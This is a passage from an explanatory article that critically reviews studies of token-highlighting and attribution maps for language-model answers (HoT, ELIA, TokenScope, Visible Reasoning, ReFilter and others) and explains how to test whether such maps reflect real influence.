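Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions were right, with up to two minutes per answer. The answers came from a pool of 120, half of which were wrong. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw the same text without them.

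| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45% | 28% |

In one case that fooled participants, the passage described an American football game in which a kicker made three field goals in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted the first two and answered "two". The third was in a later, unhighlighted sentence, which may be why readers missed it. In another case, the model highlighted the right facts but miscalculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097.

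The results varied widely between participants. If the groups were about equal in size, the spread reported in the paper implies a standard error of about 7 points for the 17-point gap for wrong answers, so that gap is unlikely to be pure chance. The gap for right answers is about 6 points, with a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

The scoring may have widened both gaps. When a participant ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgment that the answer was wrong. People without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would lower the number of both correct and incorrect answers they accepted.

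Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights still improve people's judgments overall, because models are usually right. If the measured rates are accurate, this holds only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, people would judge about 815 correctly with highlights and 782 without, but they would also accept about 45 wrong answers instead of 28. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm accepting a wrong answer does.

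The experiment doesn't show whether maps of measured influence have the same effect. But someone who sees only the colours can't tell whether they come from a measurement or from the model's own tags, so the risk probably isn't limited to HoT.

### Explaining the map in words

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web tool in which a second language model explains the colours. ELIA uses Inseq to calculate the attribution matrix and shows it as a heatmap. The second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives an image of the heatmap and a list of its highest scores, and writes a short explanation.

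Eighteen computer science students tried ELIA for about an hour each. They gave the heatmap a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. Novices still got 95% of the comprehension questions right, people with some experience of language models 98%, and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped novices keep up.

The study can't establish this, because everyone saw the explanations. With scores this close to 100%, the questions may also have been too easy to show a difference between the groups. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for background.

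A written explanation can also introduce claims that the scores don't support. ELIA tries to catch these by splitting the explanation into claims and checking each one, and 87% to 92% of the claims about attribution passed. One explanation included the claim that the input word "The" was important because it "set the formal tone". ELIA marked this claim as verified because the word's average score, 0.16, was above a threshold of 0.08. The check confirmed that the score was high but didn't test the claim about tone. To test that, one could reword the prompt without "The" and see whether the answer becomes less formal.

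### Similar colours, different measurements

Tools that colour tokens can look alike but measure different things. Inseq shows attribution scores computed with a method the user picks, such as gradients, Integrated Gradients or deletion. *RAGViz* (Wang, He and Xiong, 2024) colours the words of retrieved documents by how much attention they receive from the answer's tokens. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026), a tool for people who study AI-written code, colours each generated token by the probability the model assigned it, on a scale from red through orange and dark yellow to black.

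On a TokenScope display of the bridge answer, "1931" would be black because its probability is 0.92, whether the date came from a source in the prompt or from the model's training. TokenScope also shows attention, but in a separate view.

| Tool | What the colour measures | How the user can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Inseq | Influence, by a method the user picks | Choose the deletion method and compare |
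| RAGViz | Attention to the retrieved documents | Add or remove documents and compare the answers |
| TokenScope | Probability of each token the model wrote | Replace a token and let the model continue |
| Visible Reasoning | Mostly similarity between a source and the output | Exclude a source and run the system again |

The last tool in the table is a prototype from Amazon Web Services. Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, built it for AI agents that consult several data sources before making a recommendation. It gives each source an "influence score":

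score = 0.4 × F + 0.3 × A + 0.2 × P + 0.1 × D

F is the similarity between the source's text and the final answer. A is the text's average similarity to the model's reasoning steps, and P is the share of those steps whose similarity to the text is above 0.30. D is 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of reasoning steps linked to the source. The software measures similarity by comparing embeddings.

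If a source has no linked reasoning steps, the formula becomes 0.8 × F + 0.2. In one example, an agent gives career advice to an invented student. The student's social media profile has a similarity of 0.68 to the answer, so its score is 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 = 0.74. Every source without linked steps gets the same 0.2, however little it has in common with the answer.

A score of 0.70 or more gets the label "High", and a score from 0.40 up to 0.70 gets "Medium", each with its own colour. When the agent considered whether to buy shares in Nvidia, the company's finances scored 0.70, economic data 0.68, the share price 0.67 and news 0.66. The finances were therefore labelled "High" and the other three sources "Medium", although the highest and lowest scores were only 0.04 apart. The paper takes the order as a sign that the company's finances and the wider economy drove the recommendation more than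 news hype did. But all four texts are about the same investment, so they would probably resemble the answer whichever of them the model had used.

Anbalagan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't measure causes. They tested the ranking in three scenarios, and in each one, removing the top-ranked source changed the answer more than removing the bottom-ranked one. This is some evidence for the ranking, but a random ranking would pass all three comparisons one time in eight. The paper also doesn't report how much the answer changes when the agent runs again with the same sources.

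They then asked 50 people whether the ranking helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation, and 46 gave a thumbs up. They had no comparison group, and the question didn't test whether people could spot a bad recommendation. In the HoT study, highlights made people more likely to accept wrong answers, so a display that increases trust isn't necessarily an improvement.

Excluding a source and running the agent again is more informative than reading the scores. Without the social media profile, the agent recommended that the student become a data scientist instead of a policy analyst.

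### Researchers misread maps too

ReFilter is a retrieval system that turns retrieved passages into embeddings, gives each token a weight, and adds the weighted total to the language model's hidden state instead of putting the passages in the prompt. Chen, Ke and colleagues (*ReFilter*, 2026) compare these weights with the attention weights of an ordinary retrieval system on a test question whose answer is "Iraq". ReFilter gave high weights to "Iraq" wherever it appeared, while the attention weights were highest on a few tokens that were often not the answer. They conclude that ReFilter offers "more faithful token attribution".

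The example shows only that ReFilter's map is plausible, because the map colours the word a person would pick as evidence. Chen and colleagues didn't remove or replace "Iraq" to test whether the map is also faithful. A text search for the answer would colour the same word without measuring its influence on the output.

Another difference is that attention weights must add up to 1, while ReFilter's weights don't have to. If "Iraq" appears ten times, ReFilter can give each occurrence a weight of 0.9, but the attention weights for those ten tokens can't average more than 0.1. This may partly explain why ReFilter's map looks smoother.

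ReFilter's weights directly affect the calculation, since a token with a weight of zero adds nothing to the hidden state. In one set of tests, weighting whole passages instead of tokens lowered the average answer-quality score from 25.2 to 24.1, so the token weights appear to be useful. But a token's effect also depends on its embedding and on the model's later layers. A direct test would set the weight of "Iraq" to zero, measure how far the probability of the answer falls, and do the same for other tokens.

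Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated MExGen with deletion tests and a human evaluation. They conclude that it can give more faithful explanations than the alternatives, including a language model's own account of what influenced it. The evidence for faithfulness has to come mainly from the deletion tests, because people can judge whether an explanation is clear or convincing but can't tell from a map what influenced the model.

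### Using a map to form hypotheses

Maps can still be useful for suggesting what to test, as in the case of the restaurant assistant's faulty prompt.

For this to work, the hypothesis has to lead to a prediction that could turn out wrong. Suppose a map for "1931" colours the name "Halden" as well as the date in document A. A developer might guess that the model uses the name to find the right bridge. To test this, the developer adds a document that reads "The Marden bridge opened in 1928" and swaps the two names. If the guess is right, the model's answer about the Halden bridge should change to 1928.

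The developer also needs to change some uncoloured words. If those changes affect the answer just as much as changes to coloured words, the map was no better than picking words at random. Testing only coloured words would not show this, and it would also miss any influence the uncoloured words have on the answer.

A map should also be better than faster ways of deciding where to look. A keyword search for "1931" would find document A in a second. A map is more useful when the influential text shares no words with the answer, as with document A in the town hall example.

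All of this takes time and access to the system. A developer can change a document and rerun the model, but the students in the HoT study had two minutes per answer and could only read the text.
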